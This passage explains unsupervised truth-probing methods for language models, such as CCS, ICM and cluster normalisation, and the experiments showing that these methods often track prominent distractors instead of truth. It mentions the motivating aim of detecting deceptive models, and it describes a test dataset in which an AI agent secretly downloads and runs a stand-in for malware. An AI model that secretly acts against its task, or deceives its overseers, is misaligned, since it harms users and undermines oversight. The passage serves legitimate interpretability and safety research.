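A probe could make this zero by answering 0.5 to everything, so CCS adds a confidence loss, which is small only if at least one of the two probabilities is close to zero:

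L_confidence = [min(p_yes, p_no)]²

The total for a pair is the sum of the two.

| p_yes | p_no | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 | 0.2² = 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | (0.5 − 0.5)² = 0 | 0.5² = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | (0.9 − 0.1)² = 0.64 | 0.9² = 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0 | 0 | (0 − 1)² = 1 | 0² = 0 | 1 |

The last row shows why the confidence loss isn't enough by itself. A probe could make it zero by calling everything false. With both losses, a probe that ignores its input can't get a total below 0.20, which it reaches by always answering 0.4. To get a lower total, a probe has to use something in the activations that differs between the two versions of a question.

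A computer adjusts w and b to minimise the average loss over all pairs. The result depends somewhat on the starting point, so Burns and colleagues ran the search from ten random directions and kept the result with the lowest loss, which also requires no labels.

The trained probe gives two estimates of the probability that the answer is "yes", namely p_yes and 1 − p_no. CCS averages them:

p̃ = ½[p_yes + (1 − p_no)]

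For outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 this is ½(0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85, so the answer is "yes".

CCS sorts the answers into two groups without establishing which group is the true one. Its loss stays the same if p_yes and p_no are swapped, so outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give the same loss (0.05) as outputs of 0.2 and 0.9. A probe that marks false statements is therefore as consistent and confident as one that marks true statements. Burns and colleagues computed the accuracy on each test set with each group taken as the true one, and reported the higher figure. This takes only one bit of information from the labels, but it also means that CCS could never score below 50%, while the methods they compared it with could.

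They described a way to determine the sign (which group is true) without labels. If CCS puts two statements in different groups, one must be true and the other false. Joining them with "and" therefore makes a false statement, and joining them with "or" makes a true one. The group that CCS puts the "and" statement in is the false group, provided that the model represents the truth of compound sentences as well as it represents the truth of simple ones.

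### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets, using six language models released between 2019 and 2021. The tasks included judging whether a review was positive, choosing the more sensible ending to a story, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They compared CCS with zero-shot prompting, in which the model is given the question without solved examples and the answer is whichever option it assigns the higher probability. Models often assign a higher probability to one answer word regardless of the question, so the researchers also calibrated this baseline by moving the cut-off until each answer came up half the time.

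Calibrated zero-shot prompting averaged 67.2% accuracy across five of the models, and CCS averaged 71.2%. These averages leave out T0, which had been trained on nine of the ten datasets. Logistic regression with labels, which served as a ceiling, reached 83.7%, so CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between asking the model and training a probe with labels. The gain was almost 13 percentage points on T5 and nearly 6 on GPT-J, but on the other three models CCS was within about 2 points of the baseline, and it did worse on one of them, RoBERTa. A steadier advantage was that CCS's accuracy varied about half as much as the baseline's when the question was phrased differently.

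These numbers are now out of date. CCS excited people mainly because it could sort true from false answers much better than chance using only unlabelled activations, which was surprising and mattered more than the four-point gain.

The more ambitious hope was that CCS would keep working when a model's answers were wrong. Burns and colleagues tested this by putting a series of absurd questions and answers before each real question, such as a claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. A model that imitates its context should then answer wrongly even if it represents the right answer internally. These additions hardly affected most of the models. For UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

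The prefix may have confused the model because it was unlike the training data, rather than causing it to output one answer while representing another. Burns and colleagues report in a footnote that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, and with the absurd prefix, many of the words the model rated most probable were irrelevant ones such as numbers. The result also depended on where they read the activations. UnifiedQA has an encoder, which processes the question, and a decoder, which writes the answer. CCS accuracy held up on encoder activations but fell from 81.0% to 73.5% on decoder activations, about as large a drop as in the model's answers. So a network can retain information about the right answer even when its output has deteriorated. Researchers later ran a harder test, checking whether probes can catch a model trained to answer wrongly.

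Another experiment shows more clearly that CCS recovers more than the model's output. Burns and colleagues gave DeBERTa, a model trained to fill in blanks, product reviews with no blanks to fill, and put the answer word in the middle of the text instead of at the end. The model's output at the last token then has little to do with the question. A classifier based on that output was 71.6% accurate, while CCS was 93.7% accurate.

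A probe trained on one dataset also worked on others, even when the answer words changed from "yes" and "no" to "positive" and "negative". Training on Amazon reviews gave an average accuracy of 71.8% across tasks, slightly better than training on each task separately. Burns and colleagues took this as a sign that models may have a general representation of truth. But they recomputed the averages for each new dataset, so the method needs a batch of unlabelled examples from every task. Their description also implies that they chose the sign separately for each test set here too. If so, a direction that pointed towards truth on one task and falsehood on another would still have counted as a success.

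Perhaps the most informative comparison was with a simpler method that uses no consistency or confidence loss. It subtracts the centred "no" activation from the centred "yes" activation for every question and finds the direction along which these differences vary most. In the earlier numerical example, the difference is 2 when the answer is "yes" and −2 when it is "no", so the direction of greatest variation would be the truth direction. On the real models this method reached 70.1%, about one point less than CCS, so most of CCS's accuracy comes from the contrast pairs and the centring rather than from its loss. The simpler method also makes it easy to see the main assumption, which is that truth is the most prominent difference remaining between the two versions of a question after centring. Later experiments and proofs showed that something else is often more prominent.

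### Burns's argument about more capable models

Burns cautioned that the results didn't show that current models have beliefs in any strong sense, or that anyone could distinguish what a model believes from what a person would say. He guessed that current models only have a feature for roughly what a person would call true. He hadn't recovered any knowledge that people lack, or tested CCS on a model that deceives deliberately. He considered the method a prototype that still failed completely on some tasks. The results also left open whether future models would represent truth in a simple form on questions beyond human knowledge.

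Burns did expect that they would. He argued that if a prompt contained many questions too hard for any person, each followed by the correct answer, a good enough text predictor should continue with more correct answers, provided it could work them out. It would then have the same reason to keep track of truth as it does with ordinary text, and it might again store the result as a direction. He put the probability at 75 to 80%, though much of that rested on the possibility of adjusting the model's prompts or training to make it happen.

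Even then, a very capable model trained on human text would also represent what people would say, and CCS might find that feature instead because it obeys the same rule about "yes" and "no". Burns thought this was manageable because a model would represent only a few truth-like features at a time. Whether a sentence is true and whether people would think so are both useful for predicting text, but whether a particular person such as Bill Gates would think so is rarely useful unless the text is about him.

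If a model has only a few truth-like directions, researchers could list them by running the search repeatedly, each time looking for a direction unrelated to those already found. One of these should represent the model's own belief. Identifying it takes one bit of information if there are two candidates, and ten bits if there are 1,024. Burns suggested getting those bits from questions on which people have no opinion. On these questions, the direction for human judgement should give a probability of about 50%, while the direction for the model's own belief should give one near 0% or 100%.

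The weak point is the claim that there are only a few truth-like features. One reader constructed a simple counterexample in which a model gives every fact its own dimension, with 1 for the fact and −1 for its negation. With three facts, the direction (1, 1, 1) scores all of them correctly, but (1, −1, 1) is equally consistent and confident and gets the second fact wrong. There are 2³ = 8 such directions for three facts, and 2ⁿ for n facts. The reader didn't expect real models to store facts one by one, but thought they might store them in groups, such as claims that one political party accepts and another rejects. Every combination of groups would then be another candidate direction.

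Another reader answered that a network can't hold more features than its parameters can encode. That limits how many things the network computes, but CCS will accept any direction with a low loss, whether or not the network uses it. More rules might help. For example, a probe that marks both "P" and "if P then Q" as true should also mark Q as true, and (1, −1, 1) would fail that test whenever the first fact implies the second. Burns expected to add such constraints.

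Another criticism was that doing without labels matters less than it seems. If a model represents truth in a very simple way, a probe trained on easy labelled questions would probably find it too, because the human simulator would be the more complicated solution. If it doesn't, CCS will fail as well. On this view, what matters is how simply the model represents truth, and label-free methods are most useful as a check. A method that works without labels on questions people can answer hasn't relied on anything that would be missing on harder ones. Burns largely agreed that label-free methods are useful as a check, but still thought that enough unsupervised constraints could identify the truth and that human oversight wouldn't add much.

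### Finding labels instead of a direction

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, including Burns, 2025) describes Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which also needs no human labels but doesn't use activations. ICM searches for a set of true-false labels that are coherent as a whole according to the model, then retrains the model on them.

The main ingredient is mutual predictability. Take a set D of examples x₁, x₂ and so on, with proposed labels y₁, y₂ and so on. Hide one label, show the model all the other examples with their labels, and record the probability that it gives to the hidden one. Then do the same for each label in turn and add up the logarithms:

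P(D) = Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples)

The sum is high if the labels follow a pattern that the model recognises. A trivial pattern, such as labelling everything true, would also score well, so ICM subtracts the number of logical contradictions I(D):

U(D) = α·P(D) − I(D)

The constant α, usually between 20 and 50, sets the balance. The logical rules are simple. Two different answers to the same maths problem can't both be correct, and if A is better than B, then B isn't better than A.

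Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. Exactly one claim in each pair must be true, which leaves four possible labellings. Two of them combine a good behaviour with a bad one, such as honesty with cheating, so a model shown the labels for one pair would be bad at predicting the labels for the other. Rating lying and cheating as more harmless is consistent across the pairs, but it doesn't fit what the model has learned about the word "harmless". The labelling that rates honesty and correct code as more harmless gets the highest score. The sign problem of CCS is much smaller here because the labels are words that the model already associates with a meaning.

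Trying every labelling is impossible, as even 100 examples allow 2¹⁰⁰ of them. ICM instead starts with about eight randomly labelled examples. At each step it picks an example, which may already have a label, and gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels. It then repairs any contradictions by trying the consistent alternatives. If the total score rises, ICM keeps the change. If the score falls, ICM keeps the change with probability e^(−fall/T), where T is a "temperature" that decreases during the search. With the settings that Wen and colleagues used, a change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being kept at the first step and about 2% after a thousand steps. Accepting some lower scores early on lets the search recover from a bad start. In a test where all the initial labels were wrong, the final accuracy dropped only moderately.

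A Llama model retrained on ICM's labels judged solutions to school maths problems with 77.0% accuracy, compared with 78.1% after training on the correct labels. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the figures were 90.9% and 92.0%. CCS scored 67.0% and 63.0% on the same two tasks, but the comparison favours ICM, which retrains the whole model while CCS only fits a probe. ICM's results were good enough that Wen and colleagues suspected a mistake, so they reran the experiment from a file that contained no labels, and one of them replicated it on another model with separate code.

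On the third task, choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies, ICM reached 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for training on human labels. Each human label came from one annotator, while the test measured agreement with the majority of four people. ICM therefore predicted the group's judgement better than training on individuals' labels did, which is useful but doesn't show knowledge beyond what people have.

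An experiment on guessing an author's gender comes closer to that. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, five human annotators picked the man's post 60% of the time. A model trained with ICM was right about 80% of the time, as was one trained on the correct answers. Label-free methods are meant for tasks like this, where people can't label reliably, and here the correct answers were known, so the results could be checked. But many people mention their gender in what they write online, so the model could have learned the connection between gender and writing from such text, which wouldn't exist for a question that nobody has ever answered.

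Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a commercial-scale assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They labelled 5,000 pairs of replies with a faster variant of ICM, trained a reward model on those labels, and used it to score the assistant's replies during reinforcement learning. Another reward model, built for Anthropic's products, then graded the trained assistant. On average, the assistant did as well as one trained with high-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code.

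ICM still needs people to word the task and choose the logical rules. Similarly, *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a theoretical paper on ICM and related methods, classifies the search as unsupervised but the whole training process as semi-supervised. The model must also already have the relevant concept. When Wen and colleagues secretly defined a good poem as one that mentions the sun, ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in the task pointed to that preference.

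It is harder to know what ICM finds when several concepts would fit. In 2022 Burns deliberately avoided model outputs, arguing that they mostly predict what people would say. ICM depends on those outputs, and "what an expert would say" is probably about as predictable a pattern as "what is true". ICM's errors also aren't random. Models trained on its labels did better than models trained on equally accurate labels with random errors, presumably because ICM's errors fit the model's own understanding of the task. That helps on a benchmark, but coherent errors are also hard to notice without correct answers to compare them with.

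*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) later tested CCS, the principal-component method and a relative of ICM that needs less compute on harder data. None was reliable when the data had a feature more prominent than truth, when nearly all the examples had the same label, or when some of the questions had no answer.

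## Do the label-free methods find truth or whatever feature stands out most?

CCS looks for a probe that gives confident, opposite answers to the "yes" and "no" versions of each question. Burns expected few features other than truth to pass this test. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-no feature of a question passes the test. They had hoped to build a deception detector on CCS, but their experiments convinced them that CCS finds whatever feature is most prominent in the activations.

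### Every yes-no feature passes the test

Take any rule that gives each question a 1 or a 0, for example 1 if the question begins with "What" and 0 if it doesn't. Call this value h, and imagine a probe that outputs h for the "yes" version and the opposite for the "no" version:

p_yes = h and p_no = 1 − h

Since 1 − p_no = 1 − (1 − h) = h, the consistency loss is zero:

L_consistency = [h − h]² = 0

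Since h is either 0 or 1, the smaller output is always 0, and so is the confidence loss:

L_confidence = [min(h, 1 − h)]² = 0

The total loss is zero, the lowest possible value. The probe's final answer is the average of p_yes and 1 − p_no, which both equal h. A probe that only detects the first word of the question is therefore as good a solution as one that detects truth.

The outputs of a real probe lie strictly between 0 and 1, so a second theorem covers intermediate values. It shows that for any probe and any chosen set of answers, there is a new probe that gives all the chosen answers and has the same loss as the original. The new probe keeps the original's outputs where they already give the chosen answer and replaces each output p with 1 − p where they don't.

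Suppose a probe outputs 0.9 and 0.2 for a question, which average to 0.85, or "yes". Flipping them gives 0.1 and 0.8, which average to ½(0.1 + 0.2) = 0.15, or "no". The two outputs add up to 1.1 before the flip and 0.9 after it. Both sums miss 1 by the same amount, so the consistency loss is 0.01 each time. The original confidence loss would change from 0.2² = 0.04 to 0.1² = 0.01, because it rewards only outputs near 0. Farquhar and colleagues saw no reason for this bias and used a symmetric version in the proof and in their experiments:

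L_confidence = [min(p_yes, p_no, 1 − p_yes, 1 − p_no)]²

Flipping only rearranges these four numbers, so this loss stays at 0.1² = 0.01.

The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that they can be linear or that CCS will find them. They do remove the theoretical reason to expect CCS to find truth in particular. If CCS works on some dataset, the explanation has to come from the model's activations, and only experiments can show which features a model stores prominently.

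### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla and two versions of the 11-billion-parameter T5, one of them further trained to follow instructions. They ran CCS from 50 random starting points in each experiment. For comparison, they used the principal-component method and k-means, which sorts the differences between "yes" and "no" activations into two clusters.

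In the first experiment, the task was to judge whether a film review was positive or negative. The researchers randomly added the word "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the other half, with the same word in both versions of a contrast pair. All three methods had classified the reviews well on Chinchilla without these words, but adding them reduced accuracy to about 50%, the same as guessing. The principal-component method and k-means predicted the added word instead, and many of the CCS runs did so with 100% accuracy. Logistic regression with labels still classified the reviews well, so the activations still contained information about the sentiment, but less prominently than the added word.

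The effect depended on the data and the model. On Chinchilla, when the task was to identify the topic of a short text, the correct answer stayed more prominent than the added word, and the two simpler methods still found the answer. The instruction-trained T5 was also more resistant, although some CCS runs on it picked up the added word.

A more realistic distraction was the opinion of a fictional character, Alice. The prompt described her as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave a randomly chosen opinion of the review as hers. The three methods predicted Alice's opinion, mostly regardless of the review. One mention of her opinion was enough to cause this on Chinchilla and the ordinary T5, but it took several on the instruction-trained T5. Farquhar and colleagues warn that the probes may have detected whether the answer word at the end of the prompt matched the word in Alice's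 opinion, rather than what Alice believed.

The third experiment contained no such word to match. The prompt showed Alice sorting texts by topic and answering correctly except when the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. It ended with a text she had not answered. On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer about companies, as Alice would have, and stayed fairly accurate on other topics. The two simpler methods mostly still answered correctly, as did all the methods on the instruction-trained T5. This is weaker evidence than the banana experiment, but it is closer to the worry in eliciting latent knowledge that a probe might report what somebody else would say.

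The researchers also changed the wording of prompts without adding any distraction. On TruthfulQA, accuracy on Chinchilla rose when the prompt included an instruction to interpret questions literally and avoid common myths. Attributing the instruction to a fictional Professor Smith made little difference.

In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on Mistral-7B. The accuracy of the principal-component method rose from 66% with a plain prompt to 79% with either instruction. CCS rose from 66% to 73% with the literal instruction and 76% with the professor. Logistic regression with labels scored 81% in all three cases, so a probe could extract about as much with each wording, but the wording changed how easily a method without labels could find it. Someone without labels can't tell which wording works best.

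### How can a linear probe detect the added word?

When the team presented the work on a research forum, one reader found the banana result puzzling. The added word is the same in both versions of a question, so a probe that outputs 1 for "Banana" gives p_yes = p_no = 1. The consistency loss is then 1, and CCS should reject the probe. The probe from the first theorem instead outputs 1 for "yes" with "Banana" and for "no" with "Shed", and 0 for the other two combinations.

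A weighted sum of the two features can't do this. Let a be 1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed", and let b be 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". The score w₁a + w₂b + c would have to be positive when a and b are equal and negative when they differ. The scores for (1, 1) and (−1, −1) add up to 2c, so c would have to be positive. The scores for (1, −1) and (−1, 1) also add up to 2c, so c would have to be negative as well, which is impossible.

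One of the researchers replied that the model itself appears to store the product a × b in a separate direction. This product is 1 for exactly the two combinations the probe needs. A model might store it because later layers can then compute any yes-no function of the two features from a weighted sum of a, b and a × b.

The centring step in CCS also leaves the product a × b unchanged. Among the "yes" versions, b is always 1, so subtracting their average removes it. But a × b is 1 for half of them and −1 for the other half, so its average is zero and subtracting it changes nothing.

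Truth has the same form as a × b. Let t be 1 if the correct answer to a question is "yes" and −1 if it is "no". A version of the question is then true when t × b = 1. CCS is meant to find t × b, but it finds a × b if that is more prominent. The researcher therefore didn't see how more normalisation could remove a × b without also removing truth.

The reader thought it would be shocking if models stored such products for features in general. On "Banana" texts b and a × b are equal, so a probe trained to detect b on those texts alone can't distinguish them. A probe that mixed the two would fail on "Shed" texts, where they are opposites, and the reader hadn't seen ordinary probes fail like this. The researcher answered that ordinary probes learn b because it is normally much more prominent than the product, and that only the centring in CCS forces a probe to rely on the product. The team hadn't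 published the plots behind this explanation, and the researcher considered it speculation that the pattern is common. Laurito and colleagues cite a later investigation by Marks as evidence that models do store such combinations, even of arbitrary features.

### Why the simpler methods do almost as well

Farquhar and colleagues note that Scott Emmons had already emphasised in May 2023 how close the simpler methods come to CCS in the original results. Emmons credited the contrast pairs with most of CCS's accuracy.

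The algebra makes this less surprising. Let X and Y be the centred scores of the "yes" and "no" versions along some direction. The principal-component method looks for the direction in which X − Y varies most. Because both scores average zero,

Var(X − Y) = E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY)

where E means the average over all questions. The first two terms are large when scores are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the total when X and Y have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. A question with scores of 1 and −1 contributes 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, while one with scores of 1 and 1 contributes nothing. The simpler method thus already prefers confident and consistent directions, and it favours whichever feature produces the largest differences. Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS and the principal-component method gave the same answer more often than two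 independent methods of the same accuracy would.

Subtracting one half of a pair from the other also finds directions for many concepts besides truth. In 2016, researchers used ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he", to find a gender direction in the lists of numbers that older language software assigned to words.

Fabien Roger questioned whether CCS finds one special direction. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023), he reports that even probes with random weights can be fairly accurate, which suggests that many directions would work. He also constructed several probes that had both low CCS loss and high accuracy. This complicates Burns's plan to list a few truth-like directions and pick out the model's own belief. However, a reader replied that many accurate directions could all represent the same feature. If a model stores nearly the same number in each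 of 100 entries, each entry alone is an accurate probe, but there is only one feature.

Farquhar and colleagues had a separate reason to expect many truth-like features. A model can predict internet text more easily if it represents what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each set of beliefs would satisfy the same consistency rules as knowledge. In a talk on the work, *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, the speaker suggested looking beyond consistency, for example at whether a model represents truth with a different structure from other features.

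The team tried to catch CCS learning a group's mistaken beliefs, using statements that imply a political position, but got only inconsistent and inaccurate probes. In a poll of five of the six researchers, most were still 90 to 95% confident that CCS can discover the beliefs of other entities, and one was 75% confident. They were more than 95% confident that CCS was unlikely to be directly useful in an alignment strategy. They were only about 70% confident of the same for the wider family of unsupervised methods based on consistency, which leaves considerable room for a better method.

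A researcher who reviewed the original work about a year after its publication was more generous. The reviewer had expected CCS to fail, and took its partial success as evidence that some truth-like feature is prominent in many simple datasets and that it is worth trying the simplest method first. But the reviewer no longer thought plain CCS was a promising way to extract knowledge, and agreed with Emmons that the contrast pairs mattered more than the loss. Another researcher in the same discussion thought many people had greatly overrated the empirical results, partly because they misunderstood why the method worked.

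### Attempted repairs

Some researchers tried to improve the search, though a better search doesn't help much if the feature that best fits the criterion isn't truth. Fry, Fallows and colleagues, in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, proposed a different loss and found tentative evidence that it gives higher accuracy than CCS. Schouten and Bloem (2025) rewrote the method as an eigenproblem, a standard type of equation with an exact solution, and got accuracy similar to that of CCS.

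Laurito and colleagues tried to remove the distraction before the search begins. Their method, cluster normalisation, first averages the "yes" and "no" activations of each question. Features with opposite signs in the two versions cancel, including b, a × b and truth, while a feature such as "Banana" remains. An algorithm then groups similar averages into clusters, without the number of clusters being set in advance. Finally, the method centres the "yes" and "no" activations separately within each cluster. In the "Banana" cluster a is always 1, so a × b equals b, and centring removes both. Truth remains as long as each cluster contains some questions whose correct answer is "yes" and some whose correct answer is "no".

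Laurito and colleagues repeated two of the film-review experiments on Mistral-7B and measured how accurately the probes recovered the sentiment:

| Distraction | Method | Ordinary centring | Centring by cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% |
| Random words | Principal component | 51% | 81% |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% |
| Alice's opinion | Principal component | 68% | 69% |

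Logistic regression trained on labels scored 94% with the random words and 85% with Alice's opinion. Cluster normalisation therefore recovered much of the lost accuracy in three of the four cases. It did not make the results less sensitive to prompt wording, because that case had no added feature to remove.

The method requires the average of the two activations to contain no information about the correct answer. Laurito and colleagues say that this seems to hold in practice but needs more study. If the clusters separated positive reviews from negative ones, centring within each cluster would remove the information about truth too.

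The same experiments suggest the original failures may be less general than they first seemed. Few CCS probes on Mistral-7B seemed to follow Alice's opinion, though most identified the sentiment no better than chance. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the earlier failure on any of three models using the dataset that Farquhar and colleagues had used for the anti-capitalist Alice. Distractions did mislead the label-free probes on several other models, but usually less than the first study had suggested.

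### Tests closer to real use

Real data is unlikely to have "Banana" at the end of half the examples, so Canavan and colleagues built datasets with problems that are likely to occur in practice and tested a wider range of methods on them. They used Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters that had not been trained further to act as assistants.

They gave each method unlabelled examples of a hard task, labelled examples of an easy one, or both. The easy task was Marks and Tegmark's number comparisons. They tested CCS, the principal-component method, a probe trained only on the easy labels, and bootstrapped prompting, which is related to ICM but takes less compute. In bootstrapped prompting, the model labels some examples, these are added to the next prompt, and the cycle repeats. The comparison favoured the probes because the researchers chose the layer where CCS worked best on ordinary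 maths problems and used labels to choose the sign of the unsupervised probes.

The first task showed the model a correct and an incorrect solution to a school maths problem and asked which was more correct. In one version, the prompt attributed the answer of one solution, chosen at random, to a professor. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution changed most accuracies by less than 5 points, and changing its tense changed most by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that agreement with a stated opinion is more prominent to the model than punctuation or tense.

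They also used statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, with uncorrelated labels for factual correctness and political leaning. Every method tracked political leaning when the prompt asked about it. Even when the prompt asked about factual correctness, almost every method matched the political labels better than the factual ones, and only combinations of many principal components avoided this. Because political leaning was already present in the statements, this failure is stronger evidence than the failure with a planted word that such distractions occur in real data.

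A similar pattern appeared in comments from news sites. When the task was to identify sexually explicit comments, every method except bootstrapped prompting matched the toxicity labels about as well as, or better than, the labels for sexual explicitness. The instruction in the prompt therefore wasn't enough to determine which feature a method found.

**Unbalanced data.** Centring removes the truth signal when every question has the same correct answer, and *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* had already shown that an unbalanced training set can prevent CCS from working. This matters in practice because the cases people most want to find, such as an AI system writing malicious code, are rare.

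On maths solutions, the results only partly fitted the theory. CCS and the principal-component method did much worse when all the training solutions were correct. When all of them were incorrect, the methods did as well as on balanced data or better, although centring should have removed truth in that case too. Canavan and colleagues found this surprising, and it suggests that the simple picture of one truth feature plus one "yes" or "no" feature is incomplete.

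A harder test used sequences of ten computer commands, either from an AI agent doing its assigned task or from one that secretly downloaded and ran a harmless stand-in for malware. The training examples were 50%, 99% or 100% safe, and AUROC measured how well each method ranked safe sequences above malicious ones. With 99% or 100% safe examples, only the probe trained on number comparisons exceeded 0.75. It reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model, partly because it never used the unbalanced data. On the 8-billion-parameter model it reached only 0.67, while CCS reached 0.75 with balanced training data.

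Even with balanced data, the label-free methods did poorly. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account published in March 2026, attributes this partly to prominent features such as the length of an answer. A weaker model also wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but no commands in the malicious ones, so a high score could partly reflect which model wrote the commands.

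**Questions without a definite answer.** The last test mixed maths solutions with political claims, such as the claim that the right to bear arms is fundamental to personal liberty. A good method should give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to incorrect ones, and intermediate scores to political claims that are neither true nor false. To measure this, Canavan and colleagues computed how much of the variation in all the scores came from the maths problems:

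relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

G stands for the maths scores, P for the political scores, and μ for their averages. If the maths scores are evenly split between 1 and −1 and all the political scores are 0, the result is 0.5/0.5 = 1, which is ideal. If the political scores are also split between 1 and −1, the result is 0.5/1 = 0.5, because the method gives politics scores as extreme as those it gives maths. A method that only separates maths from politics gets a result near zero, because the two averages are far apart.

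Some methods ranked the maths solutions with an AUROC above 0.8, but none of the methods without labels for the mixed task reached a relative confidence of 60%. CCS separated the examples largely by subject. Bootstrapped prompting confidently scored politically liberal claims as correct. A probe trained with labels, including a target of 0.5 for political claims, did much better, so the model's activations contained enough information for the task. Canavan and colleagues concede that few real datasets would mix such different material. That mix may partly explain why CCS separated the examples by subject.

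### Can combining methods help?

The researchers also tried two remedies. In one, they trained a single probe using the CCS loss on the hard examples and an ordinary supervised loss on the easy ones. They hoped the hard examples would help identify relevant features and the easy labels would rule out the wrong ones.

The other remedy was to combine many predictors, in case one of them tracked truth. Canavan and colleagues used 128 or 256 predictors, which were either random probes or principal components. In one version, they added the predictors one at a time, reversing any that disagreed with the combination so far on at least half the examples. This prevents predictors with opposite signs from cancelling out, but it doesn't distinguish truth from political leaning.

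Another version weighted each predictor by its AUROC on the easy labels, in proportion to e^((AUROC − 0.5)/0.1). A predictor with an AUROC of 0.9 therefore counts about 20 times as much as one with 0.6. This should help if the feature that works on number comparisons is the same one that matters for the hard task.

Combining principal components helped with the PolitiFact statements, where the result did not track political leaning. With the news comments, methods still tracked toxicity when the same approach was used. In the mixed test of maths and politics, combining principal components by their performance on easy labels ranked the maths solutions relatively poorly. The remedies sometimes improved on the individual methods, but no method did reliably well on all three challenges.

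Canavan and colleagues didn't test methods that retrain the language model, so their results don't directly cover the full version of ICM. They also didn't test more elaborate consistency rules or models that deliberately interfere with the search.

### Why a failure can go unnoticed

On questions nobody can answer, a label-free method's loss does little to reveal a mistake, because a probe that has learned political leaning can have as low a loss as one that has learned truth. Agreement between methods isn't strong evidence either, because CCS and the principal-component method tend to find the same prominent feature.

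Checking the method on questions with known answers helps only if those questions resemble the hard ones. The CCS probes that matched the anti-capitalist Alice's opinions were fairly accurate on topics other than companies. A tester who had answers only for texts about films, animals and albums could have approved one of these probes and then trusted its wrong answers about companies. Similarly, Canavan and colleagues warn that someone could use such a method to look for AI systems breaking the law in ways people wouldn't notice, and discover only after a catastrophic failure that it doesn't work.

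Researchers can add a distraction, such as Alice's opinion, and see whether the probe follows it. Farquhar and colleagues proposed their experiments as sanity checks like this for future methods. A probe that fails such a check is unreliable, but one that passes could still follow a feature that nobody thought to test. Unbalanced data is also hard to correct without labels. Canavan and colleagues suggest guessing the labels with a weak classifier and using them to choose a more balanced training set, but the classifier's guesses could also follow the wrong feature.

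## Does one direction track truth across topics, phrasings and tasks?

Training on labelled statements stops a probe from following the wrong feature only if the statements separate that feature from truth. Most early truth probes were trained on plain affirmative sentences such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya." Adding "not" to such a sentence reverses its label without requiring new knowledge, so negation is an easy test. A probe that tracks truth should still classify the negated sentences correctly.

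### Negated sentences

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, ran this test on Azaria and Mitchell's classifier. They rebuilt the classifier, a small neural network, for a 60-layer LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters, using activations from three late layers. After training on other topics, it correctly labelled 81 to 83% of statements about scientific facts, but only 37 to 41% of negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

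About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score 50%. A score of 37% means the classifier tended to give the wrong answer. A feature that only registers how closely words such as "earth" and "sun" are associated would have this effect.

More varied training data helped only a little. Levinstein and Herrmann added the affirmative versions of the test statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training set. The training set then covered every fact in the test and included many sentences with "not", but the classifier labelled only 53 to 60% of the negated scientific facts correctly.

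Linear probes did better when Marks and Tegmark trained them on statements together with their opposites. The model could still have either one truth direction that can't be identified from affirmative sentences alone, or a separate direction for each kind of sentence.

### A direction that flips

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed that two directions are involved. They approximate the activation a of a statement as

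a ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The polarity p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one, and μ is the average activation of statements with the same topic and polarity. The general truth direction t_G always points from false to true. Along the polarity-sensitive direction t_P, true affirmative statements score higher than false ones, but the order reverses for negated statements. The product τ·p is 1 if the statement would be true without any "not", and −1 otherwise.

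For a worked example, let μ be zero, t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2). Four sentences about the Spanish word "dos", which means "two", then have these activations:

| Sentence | τ | p | Activation | Score on (2, 4) | Score on (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dos" means "two" | 1 | 1 | (1, 2) | 10 | 2 |
| "Dos" means "enemy" | −1 | 1 | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |
| "Dos" does not mean "enemy" | 1 | −1 | (1, −2) | −6 | 2 |
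| "Dos" does not mean "two" | −1 | −1 | (−1, 2) | 6 | −2 |

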